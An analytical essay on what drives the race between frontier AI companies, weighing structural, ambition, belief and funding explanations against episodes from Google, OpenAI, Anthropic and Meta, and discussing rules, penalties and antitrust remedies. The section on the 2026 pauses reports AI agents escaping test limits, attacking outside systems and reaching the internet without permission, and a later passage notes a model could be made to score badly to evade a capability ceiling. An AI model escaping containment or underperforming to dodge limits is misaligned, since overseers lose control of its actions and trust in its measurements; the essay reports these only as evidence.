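| Event | Structural | Ambition | Belief | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new leader takes over | Pace stays the same | Pace depends on how much the new leader wants to win | Pace depends on the new leader's convictions | Pace stays the same unless funding changes |
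| All close rivals slow down | The company slows too | It presses on to win | It presses on for the cures, or relaxes if it feared those rivals | It presses on while its bills and targets stay the same |
| The company gains a large lead | It spends some of the lead on safety | It relaxes only once victory looks secure | It presses on for the cures, or relaxes if it feared those behind | It presses on if its investors expect more growth |
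| Everyone sees new evidence of danger | It waits for its rivals, unless the danger is extreme | It slows less than others, or argues that it should be in charge | It slows if it had thought the danger small | It slows when investors or lenders take fright |
| Money tightens | Companies in similar positions cut back alike | The founder cuts other things to protect research and his own control | It protects whatever its beliefs favour, such as medicine | Companies that need new money soonest change most |
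| Founders control some companies and not others | No difference between companies in similar positions | Pace depends more on the founder where he has control | Convictions matter more where the founder has control | Companies under founder control hurry less |
| Governments offer a binding common rule | It supports the rule | It supports the rule if its founder can still win and stay in charge | It opposes the rule if delay costs lives, and supports it if it binds those it fears | It supports the rule if its investors don't lose by it |

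The belief column is the least consistent because the account covers convictions that predict different behaviour. A founder who fears a particular rival should feel less pressure to race when that rival slows down, but one motivated by the deaths that AI might prevent should not. Unless a company's leaders say beforehand which conviction is moving them, almost any behaviour will fit some version of the account.

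### Which tests are strongest

The best test of the structural account is what a company does when its close rivals slow down for reasons unrelated to it, such as a data centre fire or a court order. A slowdown caused by a frightening discovery is a much less useful test, because the discovery might also slow the company directly.

To see how much one such case could tell us, suppose that one of the four accounts is right about the main cause, and that each starts with a 25% chance of being right. Say that a company would slow down after its rivals did with 70% probability if the structural account were right, and 20% if any other were. The chance that the structural account is right then rises to 54% if the company slows down and falls to 11% if it doesn't. Seeing only that the company is racing leaves each account at 25%, because all four predict it.

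If the leading company slows down and the one behind it doesn't, we can't conclude that the second has an ambitious founder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a pattern of restraint between two companies that want only profit. The company that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits. We would have to wait until the two were level to judge the second company's motives.

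A large lead is nearly as good a test, since a company that is well ahead doesn't need to keep up with anyone. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, what a leader does with its lead depends on its enmity, or how much it would hate to lose. With a lead of 0.3, a leader whose enmity is 0.3 takes every precaution, while one whose enmity is 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. But the company has to know that it is ahead, and even the most cautious leader has no reason to slow down while safety research can still handle its models.

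Offering a common rule is a poor test, because almost everyone in the tipped game would accept it. For the founder with a private benefit, joint care is worth 100 and joint racing 40. For the lab that underestimates the danger, the figures are 50 and 30, and for the lab with the funding penalty, 20 and −10. All three would support a rule that bound both labs, as would a lab with no push. The only difference is that each of the three would gain 15 by cheating while the other lab kept to the rule. We would therefore learn much more from attempts to evade a rule than from support for one.

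Support may also be an attempt at regulatory capture, as David Sacks alleges of Amodei's plan. A leader who asked for a rule that bound his own company more tightly than those behind it would be harder to suspect of this. An outright refusal is more revealing than support, because a company that is truly trapped should want a way out. (It might still refuse if it doubted that the rule would bind its competitors in practice.)

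The replacement test works better early in a race than late. Once lab B has followed lab A into the race, replacing lab A's founder doesn't change the pace, even though that founder may still have started it.

Shared evidence of danger is useful mainly for testing the belief account, and the order in which companies respond matters as much as whether they do. Suppose both labs are already Fast, lab A's founder has his private benefit, and their estimates of the loss rise together. Lab B slows when the loss passes 600. Lab A would stay Fast until the loss passed 1,200 if lab B did too, but it slows once lab B is Careful. Someone who saw only the end result would conclude that both labs had responded sensibly to a danger, and would miss that lab B had to slow first.

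Changes in the amount of funding give weaker tests. A funding squeeze slows companies whether investors demand speed or only make it possible. It may also make companies less patient. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care less about distant profits are more likely to race, so a higher cost of capital can speed up a race even if no investor asks for speed. A change in the *terms* of funding, with the amount held fixed, would be much more informative.

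Comparing founder-controlled companies with others is the weakest test in the table. Founders tend to get voting control when their companies are already doing well, so that success may also explain the companies' speed.

### Too few companies, and leaders who know they are being watched

With only five large AI companies outside China, even a perfect pattern can be a coincidence. If founders controlled two of the five, those two would be the fastest by chance one time in ten. Counting several events helps less when they share a cause. In the example above, three independent cases in which a company slowed after its rivals did would raise the probability of the structural account from 25% to 93%. But if one frightening incident makes three companies slow down in the same week, that is closer to one case than to three.

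Laboratory experiments can supply more cases, but reactions are hard to isolate there too. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, but the opponent's choice was partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. They therefore warn against reading this as the effect of one move on the next. A computer opponent that chose Unsafe at random would solve the problem, because its moves would not depend on the player.

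In their experiment, players who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, though this result was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. Nobody can be reacting to an opponent in the first round, so the result suggests that players' own dispositions also affect their choices. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent evidence is what founders did and wrote before they had competitors to worry about.

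Release dates can mislead as well. Outsiders mostly see the models that companies release, and these lag behind what the companies have built. Suppose a company releases a model three weeks after a rival's launch. If the model took six months to train and test, the company can't have started work on it in response, although it may have brought the release forward. Records of when training runs began would show reactions much better than release dates do. The lag also affects behaviour. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for either to hold back.

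Leaders know that observers are trying to work out why they race, and they have reasons to favor one explanation. Saying "We have no choice" excuses a leader and helps him argue for rules that bind his competitors, though in the tipped game it may be true. His statements are better evidence when he commits in advance to a real sacrifice, for example by promising to stop a named training run if two rivals stop theirs, and lets an outside inspector check. Even then, a leader who knew that observers took pauses as proof of sincerity might pause a run he was going to delay anyway, so it would help to know how much the pause set the company back.

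The hardest problem is that the race partly determines who takes part in it. In a hypothetical group of a hundred people who want to start AI companies, half are unusually ambitious. If investors back one in five of the ambitious people and one in fifty of the others, ten of the eleven resulting companies will have ambitious founders. Someone who surveyed the industry would find ambition nearly everywhere and might conclude that it caused the race, but it would be at least as accurate to say that competition for money had filtered out most of the less ambitious founders. Investors also sort themselves, since people who dislike gambling on rapid growth don't buy shares in companies that depend on it.

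This filtering makes it hard to isolate the effect of founders' ambition. When nearly every founder is ambitious, there are hardly any cautious ones to compare them with, and a departing chief executive's most likely successors have passed through the same filter. Controlling for ambition by comparing only companies with equally ambitious founders can also mislead. If competition speeds companies up partly by putting ambitious people in charge, that comparison removes part of competition's effect and makes the structural account look weaker than it is.

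## What happened when leaders, rivals or funding changed

Comparing a company with itself before and after a change avoids part of the filtering problem, because the same founders, with the same ambition, were there both times. Several changes in the AI industry can serve as tests, but none cleanly isolates a single cause, since rivals, leaders and money sometimes changed in the same month.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

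Google had working chatbots long before most people had talked to one. It described a system called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but released neither to the public. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google's executives had turned down requests to release the chatbot because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

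OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to CNBC, Google's leaders were still telling staff at a meeting two weeks later that a chatbot that made things up would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. By the end of December, management had declared a "code red", the New York Times reported. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Bloomberg later reported that an executive responsible for AI ethics had overruled reviewers on her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that a group of senior leaders had made the decision.

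The structural account predicts this change, while the other three do not easily explain its timing. Sundar Pichai was chief executive throughout, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, always held a majority of the votes. If they had badly wanted to be first with a chatbot, they could have released LaMDA in 2021. The idea that AI might cure diseases was also not new to Google in December 2022.

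However, ChatGPT both gave Google a rival and showed that millions of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes. A monopolist that had learned this from a survey might have released one too, though probably less hastily. Shareholders may also have played a part. When Bard made a factual error in an advertisement in February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, so investors were clearly watching the contest. But they were also reacting to a rival, so their pressure was one way competition affected Google.

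Competition may also have renewed the ambition of Google's founders. The New York Times reported that Pichai brought Page and Brin back to review the company's plans, and in 2025 Brin told staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, also took the rivalry with Google personally, saying he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

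Google was already building large models quickly, and the arrival of a rival mainly changed how soon it was willing to release them. Siegler (2026) remarks in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google got "caught flat-footed" although it had developed the underlying technology itself. But in April 2022, when no chatbot was threatening its search business, Google had already announced PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as OpenAI's GPT-3.

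### Altman's five days out of office

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board then chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. This unintentionally set up a good test of whether a new leader would slow the company, because Shear came from outside it and had written two months earlier that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, the right speed was one or two. By the following Tuesday night, Altman had a deal to return.

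Shear led OpenAI for only about three days, so we can't tell whether it would have slowed down under him. A slowdown would have strongly supported the ambition and belief accounts, while an unchanged pace would have strongly supported the structural account. When he took the job, Shear wrote that he wouldn't have accepted it unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models, which suggests a smaller slowdown than his earlier remark implied.

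We can still ask why he lasted such a short time. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. They had at least three reasons to sign:

- **Shares.** Investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation at the start of the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned.
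- **Microsoft's offer.** This made the threat believable, because nobody who left would be out of work. It was also a form of competition, since a rival employer was ready to take the entire staff.
- **Loyalty.** Many employees liked Altman, and the board gave them little explanation of what he had done wrong.

The shares, unlike the other two reasons, explain why employees would threaten to leave for Microsoft without wanting to go. People who cared only about working for Altman could have gone, but their OpenAI shares would then have been worth very little. Business Insider later quoted an employee as saying that nobody had wanted to go, which fits a threat meant to save OpenAI and the value of their shares.

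We also can't infer from 700 signatures that 700 people were loyal. Once most of the researchers had signed, even employees who sympathised with the board had a reason to sign, because a lab without researchers wasn't worth staying at. A small group with strong feelings or a lot of shares could have led the rest to sign, much as one lab can lead another to race.

There is little evidence that the board was trying to slow OpenAI down, although people often describe the crisis as a cautious board attempting this and losing to financial interests. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published that summary after Altman had won, so it isn't neutral, but Shear also wrote during the crisis that no specific disagreement about safety had led to the dismissal.

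The second half is better supported. A nonprofit board with full legal power to replace the chief executive couldn't enforce its decision, partly because the employees' wealth depended on the company's growth. This partly supports the capital account, though the pressure came from staff who owned shares and not from a lender's terms. It also means that the filter on who leads an AI company continues after its founding, because a leader whom the staff expect to shrink the company may be forced out within days.

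### A pledge that came to depend on having a lead

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what anyone else was doing. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors continued.

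The same founders ran Anthropic in 2023 and in 2026, and they had not said they cared less about safety. But by 2026 their competitors were closer and the stakes were higher. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes no precautions once it has lost its lead. Anthropic didn't go that far, but it made a pause depend on its lead, as the structural account predicts.

Financial pressure may also help explain the change. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, and investors can't have liked a promise to pause. But if money had been the only reason, Anthropic could have dropped the promise altogether instead of keeping it for times when it led. A company has to pay its bills whether or not it is ahead, so its creditors had no reason to want that part kept. The founders may also have kept it because they expected it would rarely bind them.

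A rule of this kind restrains very little if every company adopts it. Only one can be ahead at a time, so at most one would pause, and none would when they were level. The rule also gives a worried company a reason to race, because it must take the lead before it can be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the same problem at Anthropic. He thinks the company can pull others towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that this works best when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its rivals copy both.

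This theory gives Anthropic a reason to move fast that doesn't come from the market. A founder who believed it would want to lead even if second place were just as profitable. This belief is about influence, and it is hard to tell apart from the wish to put AI in the safest hands.

Anthropic restrained itself at least once when it was ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If structural traps drive the race, a company would hold back when it was far enough ahead to do so, while a company driven by winning or the next quarter's revenue would have kept the lead. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, made months later. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model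 internally to build the next one.

### The pauses of 2026

During 2026, AI agents at more than one company escaped the limits of their tests and attacked outside systems. Everyone could now see the danger, so a company that had raced only because it underestimated the danger would be expected to slow down, while one trapped by competition would be expected to wait for its rivals to slow down first.

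OpenAI was the first to slow down, pausing some of its training in August. Business Standard reported that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call the September pause costly and say they decided on it without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

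Anthropic followed on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following.

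OpenAI's pause is evidence against a strict trap, in which racing is the best choice whatever rivals do. OpenAI stopped without any promise from its competitors, and Anthropic released a new model that same month. But the pause may have been in OpenAI's own interest. A model that breaks out of its test environment is hard to sell and can bring lawsuits. According to Siegler, the White House was also already planning in August to vet the strongest models before their release. If the incidents increased OpenAI's own potential losses, slowing down could be rational in the two-lab game even against a Fast rival.

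Another reading is that companies can afford short pauses even when they are trapped. If three labs in Gan's model are level and one pauses alone, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls as follows:

| Length of the pause | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Six weeks | 31% |
| Six months | 24% |
| One year | 17% |
| Two years | 8% |

In this model, a lab that pauses for six weeks loses about two percentage points, though the extra time also brings some benefit. A racing lab has already slowed to the point where the benefit of another month would fall just short of the loss, so by its own reckoning the first few extra weeks leave it almost no worse off. Gan never measured how much a head start is worth, so the table can't show how much a lab would really lose by pausing. It does illustrate that a six-week pause is compatible with a strong trap.

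Amodei disagrees that six weeks is a small delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The report also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company improving at twice its earlier rate would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if all progress stopped for six weeks.

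And progress didn't stop. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some of it, as Amodei acknowledges according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. I think the strongest of these complaints is the last, because an outsider can't compare a delay with a schedule that only the company knows. (Tech Trenches does accept that something probably moved, since Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.)

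Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI had. It may have been matching OpenAI, as in a stag hunt, but both companies had seen the same incidents and may have been responding to the danger rather than to each other. Which company moved first also depends on which decisions one counts, because Anthropic had held back Mythos before any of OpenAI's pauses.

The pauses therefore show that a company can slow down alone, which leaders sometimes come close to denying, but not that it can *stay* slow alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and six weeks is only about 2% of five years. A better test would be whether Anthropic extends the delay if it is dissatisfied in January and a rival has just overtaken it.

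### OpenAI short of money, Anthropic with plenty

On 12 September, the day Amodei first called for pacing, Altman told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list its shares now. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that this put the listing off until at least 2027. Altman gave safety as his reason. The journalist Deirdre Bosa, quoted by 张 in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, pointed out that listed companies face quarterly reports and a share price that moves every second, and that "we need to slow down" is hard to tell their investors. If Altman was avoiding that pressure, he at least believes that investors push AI companies to race. He may also have been avoiding a comparison with Anthropic, whose revenue was growing very fast.

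OpenAI's private fundraising then went badly. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc*, citing the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By the deadline at the end of October, it had secured only about $11 billion. At the average rate of its spending plans through 2030, that would pay for less than four weeks of computing. Even so, the lower valuation was almost 50% above the one investors had accepted in March.

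If investors had been the main cause of OpenAI's speed, OpenAI should have changed more than its rivals when those investors held back. It is too early to tell whether it did. The September pause came before the shortfall, so the shortfall can't have caused it. A month after the deadline, Altman and Brockman still wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. The pause could also have put investors off, though they had other reasons for caution. Technology shares were having their worst month since the spring of 2025, and Anthropic was about to ask many of the same institutions for money.

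Some observers suspected that the companies were calling for a slower pace because they were short of money. 张 finds it more persuasive that they were managing investors' expectations, because "we are slowing down for safety" goes over better than "we can't afford this". Siegler mentions a similar theory, along with the possibility that the labs had run out of computing power. But a company short of money should also stop ordering computers, and Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August, according to Randall. The theory fits OpenAI somewhat better, but OpenAI's spending plans had been rising too.

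Anthropic's listing fits less well with the view that investor pressure makes AI companies race. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Investors could read this before they bought shares in the largest offering on record, so they evidently didn't insist on a company that never pauses. But Anthropic chose the delay before it had any public shareholders, so the delay can't show how a listed company behaves under pressure from them.

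### How markets reacted to two slowdowns

In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and in November one company announced that it had slowed down alone. If investors fear losing a race, the November announcement should worry a lab's shareholders more than Amodei's call.

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, chipmakers fell sharply. Nvidia fell 3.2% and Intel 5.6% in early trading, while Meta and Alphabet each rose about 2%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* reported that the S&P 500 closed only 0.5% lower.

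Oil prices were also rising that day, inflation had accelerated, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days. But those pressures should hurt most technology companies, so they don't easily explain why chip buyers' shares rose while chip sellers' shares fell. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, interpreted the split as investors separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

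This is some of the better evidence that the spending is a trap. Shareholders of Meta and Alphabet seem to have welcomed the idea that everyone might spend less, as players in a prisoner's dilemma would. It also fits the argument that suppliers gain from a race even when the companies racing don't. Amazon is an awkward case because its shares fell about 1% even though it buys enormous numbers of chips, but it also rents computers to AI labs and would lose business if they slowed.

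The labs themselves weren't publicly traded in September, but on the trading platform Hyperliquid, assets linked to OpenAI fell 7% and those linked to Anthropic fell 2.8%, according to 张. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing the same day, which would have disappointed its investors regardless of any comments about pacing.

When Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, its shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.9%. This is the opposite of what the fear of losing a race predicts, and it would be tempting to conclude that investors reward caution. There were several other reasons for the rise:

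- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's models had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which would suggest that its technology was further ahead than people thought.
- The shares had fallen the week before, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the rise as a rebound.
- The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, as Tech Trenches points out, so funds that track them had to buy.
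- The delay was already in the prospectus, so careful investors knew about it.

A realistic effect would also be too small to see. With the invented valuations used earlier, losing two percentage points of its chance to lead would cost a company about $50 billion, or 3% of its value. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that Anthropic's shares had fallen 9% on their second day of trading. Nobody could pick out a 3% loss among daily swings of that size, so we can say only that the delay didn't cause a major sell-off.

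Customers may matter more than shareholders here. Hornstein reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that talk of pacing had unsettled some start-ups that buy from the two companies. If such customers left for a faster rival, that would be an example of the structural mechanism, but unsettled customers may not leave.

### Meta spends while its shares fall

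Mark Zuckerberg controls about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't order him to speed up or slow down. In October 2025 Meta raised its forecast of that year's capital spending to at least $70 billion, mostly because of AI, and said that spending would grow considerably more in 2026. Its shares fell 11% the next day. Zuckerberg had said a few weeks earlier that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the greater risk was being too slow to reach superintelligence.

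These shareholders weren't demanding speed, or at least not at that price. A founder pressing on while they sell fits the ambition explanation and counts against the idea that investors are pushing companies to race. Zuckerberg's remark fits a belief in superintelligence, or a fear that competitors will get there first, just as well.

Part of the fall in Meta's shares was unrelated to AI, because Meta reported a one-off tax charge of about $16 billion in the same results. Alphabet also raised its spending plans that day, and its shares rose. Alphabet rents out computers, so its investors could see who would pay for the new ones, but Meta had no such business. Investors may therefore have objected to spending on computers without customers for them, rather than to speed itself.

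Founder control also has limits. In 2022, when Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality and AI, its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value and a shareholder published an open letter asking for cuts. Zuckerberg raised the spending forecast anyway, and the shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Two weeks later he dismissed 11,000 employees and trimmed the forecast. So shareholders seem to have influenced him once the share price had fallen far enough, even though they lacked the votes to overrule him.

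Comparing Meta with Amazon weakens the case that Zuckerberg's personality explains Meta's spending. In October 2026, investors increasingly doubted that investment in data centres would pay off in time, yet Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all kept raising their planned spending, according to CzechCrunch. Founders control the votes at Meta and Alphabet but not at Amazon. If companies with and without founder control respond to investors' doubts in the same way, their common situation is a simpler explanation than Zuckerberg's character.

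But that situation doesn't force every company to build the best model. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own shares in OpenAI and in Anthropic, so they would profit from a rival's success, and both can sell computing to whoever wins. They still develop frontier models, but less vigorously than their competitors. A company with a good alternative can apparently race less hard, which is evidence against a strict structural trap. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on.

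### Which account each episode favours

| Episode | Account it favours | How strongly | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's response to ChatGPT | Structural | Strongly for releases, weakly for development | ChatGPT also revealed that people wanted chatbots |
| Altman's dismissal and return | Capital, through employees' shares | Weakly to moderately | Loyalty and Microsoft's offer pointed the same way |
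| Anthropic's changed pledge | Structural | Moderately | Anthropic was raising money that month |
| OpenAI's pauses | Belief, since new evidence of danger changed its conduct | Weakly, but moderately against a strict trap | Pausing may have been in its commercial interest |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | None clearly | Weakly against a strict trap | Only Anthropic knows the original schedule |
| OpenAI's funding shortfall | None yet | Too early to judge | Little time has passed |
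| Share prices in September | Structural, with suppliers gaining from the race | Weakly to moderately | Oil, inflation and interest rates |
| Share prices in November | None | Hardly at all | Encryption rumours and index funds |
| Spending at Meta and Amazon | Structural, and against investors demanding speed | Moderately | Investors may have objected only to the cost |

The rows are not all independent evidence. OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay and both market reactions followed from the same incidents, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Google's response and Anthropic's changed pledge are the best pair of independent cases, because they came more than three years apart and at different companies. Both support the structural account.

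Ambition isn't the leading explanation in any row, partly because nothing has tested it properly. No frontier company has spent even a month under a leader who wanted to move much more slowly than the founder did. Only one board has appointed such a leader, and he left before he could change anything.

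## What each explanation implies for intervention

If a founder's ambition drives an AI company, a new leader might slow it down. If competition drives it, a new leader will soon be racing too, and only a restraint on all the companies at once will help. Anyone who wants to slow the race therefore needs to know the cause or find a remedy that works whatever the cause is.

### A limit that binds everyone

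The remedy for a structural trap is a common rule. In September Amodei proposed three steps towards one. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November he moved on to legislation, with five principles that La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises:

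- Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successor.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards weren't good enough.

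The waiting period would do little at first and more as AI research speeds up. If each model helps build the next and development takes four months, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to seven months. If AI later cut development time to almost nothing, the wait would still hold companies to about four generations a year. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and older models could continue the research during it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

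Altman and Brockman instead propose a ceiling on capability that would rise as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. A company could evade the ceiling by making its model score badly, which is much easier than making it score well, so inspectors would need access to the model itself. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

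Penalties matter because a limit without them leaves every lab free to cheat. The two-lab game with a loss of 300 gives a rough idea of how large they would have to be. The expected penalty for going Fast has to exceed these amounts:

| What pushes the lab to race | If its rival is Careful | If its rival is still Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Only its rival | No penalty needed | 15 |
| A founder's private benefit of 100 | 15 | 45 |
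| A belief that it would lose only 100 | 15 | 25 |
| A funding penalty of 30 for being Careful | 15 | 45 |

Ending a race takes a bigger penalty than keeping one from restarting. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the violation. If they catch 30% of violations, the fine has to exceed 150, one and a half times the prize, to stop every kind of lab in the middle of a race. If they catch 90%, a fine over 50 is enough. Good inspection can therefore remove the need for fines so large that no government would impose them.

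The companies that signed the White House Accord accepted inspection but no limit on their speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both. The government appoints no common auditor, and there is no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The auditors could still be useful later if there were a speed limit for them to enforce.

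### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Because laws take time, Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output, regardless of their purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

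Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this law to four versions of a joint pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had designed two years earlier:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when anyone's model fails a safety test | Considerable |
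| Each company promises a shared auditor to pause after a failure, even a rival's | Uncertain, though the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| The law requires a pause | None |

The legally safest way for companies to slow down together is to have the government order it, which is one reason a sincere leader might ask for regulation. Felstead thinks courts would probably accept most other safety cooperation, such as sharing incident reports. But both the government and private parties can sue, and fear of a lawsuit may be enough to deter companies. Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it could count as an illegal agreement once a competitor accepted the help.

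Felstead's main suggestion for pauses is to amend a 1993 law that protects joint research. Under that law, courts judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that register can avoid triple damages. The law doesn't cover restrictions on output, however. Felstead would make a narrow exception for safety pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress made a similar exception in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks.

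### Reducing what a founder can win

Founders' ambition calls for different measures, such as a time limit on their extra votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, wants such arrangements to end within seven years of a listing, whereas Anthropic's can last as long as at least three founders or their successors remain. Another measure is a board that can dismiss a chief executive in practice. OpenAI's board had the legal power to do so in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last, so a board also needs a successor whom the staff will accept and reasons it can publish. Letting employees sell their shares on a schedule that doesn't depend on who is in charge would also help.

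A fine on the company doesn't take away a founder's fame or power, so personal penalties may work better against founders driven by ambition. Since 2016, British regulators have been able to fine or ban senior bankers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they manage. A very rich founder who wants to be the one who builds advanced AI would fear a ban from running an AI company much more than a fine.

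Governments could also make winning less attractive by preventing any one company from controlling how people use the most powerful AI. They might do this by supervising the strongest models, whoever built them. In a passage quoted by Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI rejects "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", but this expresses a preference without providing a way to achieve it. In the two-lab game, reducing the founder's private benefit from 100 to below 50 would keep him Careful if his rival is Careful, but even reducing it to zero wouldn't be enough if his rival is Fast.

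Sharing the commercial prize would do more. If the winner had to give the loser over a quarter of a prize worth 100, the difference between winning and losing would fall below 50, and a lab with no other reason to race would choose Careful even against a Fast rival. Sharing would also weaken the incentive to make a better product. Two companies that arranged this between themselves would be running a profit-sharing cartel, so governments would have to require it through taxes or legislation.

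### Changing minds, and refusing to work

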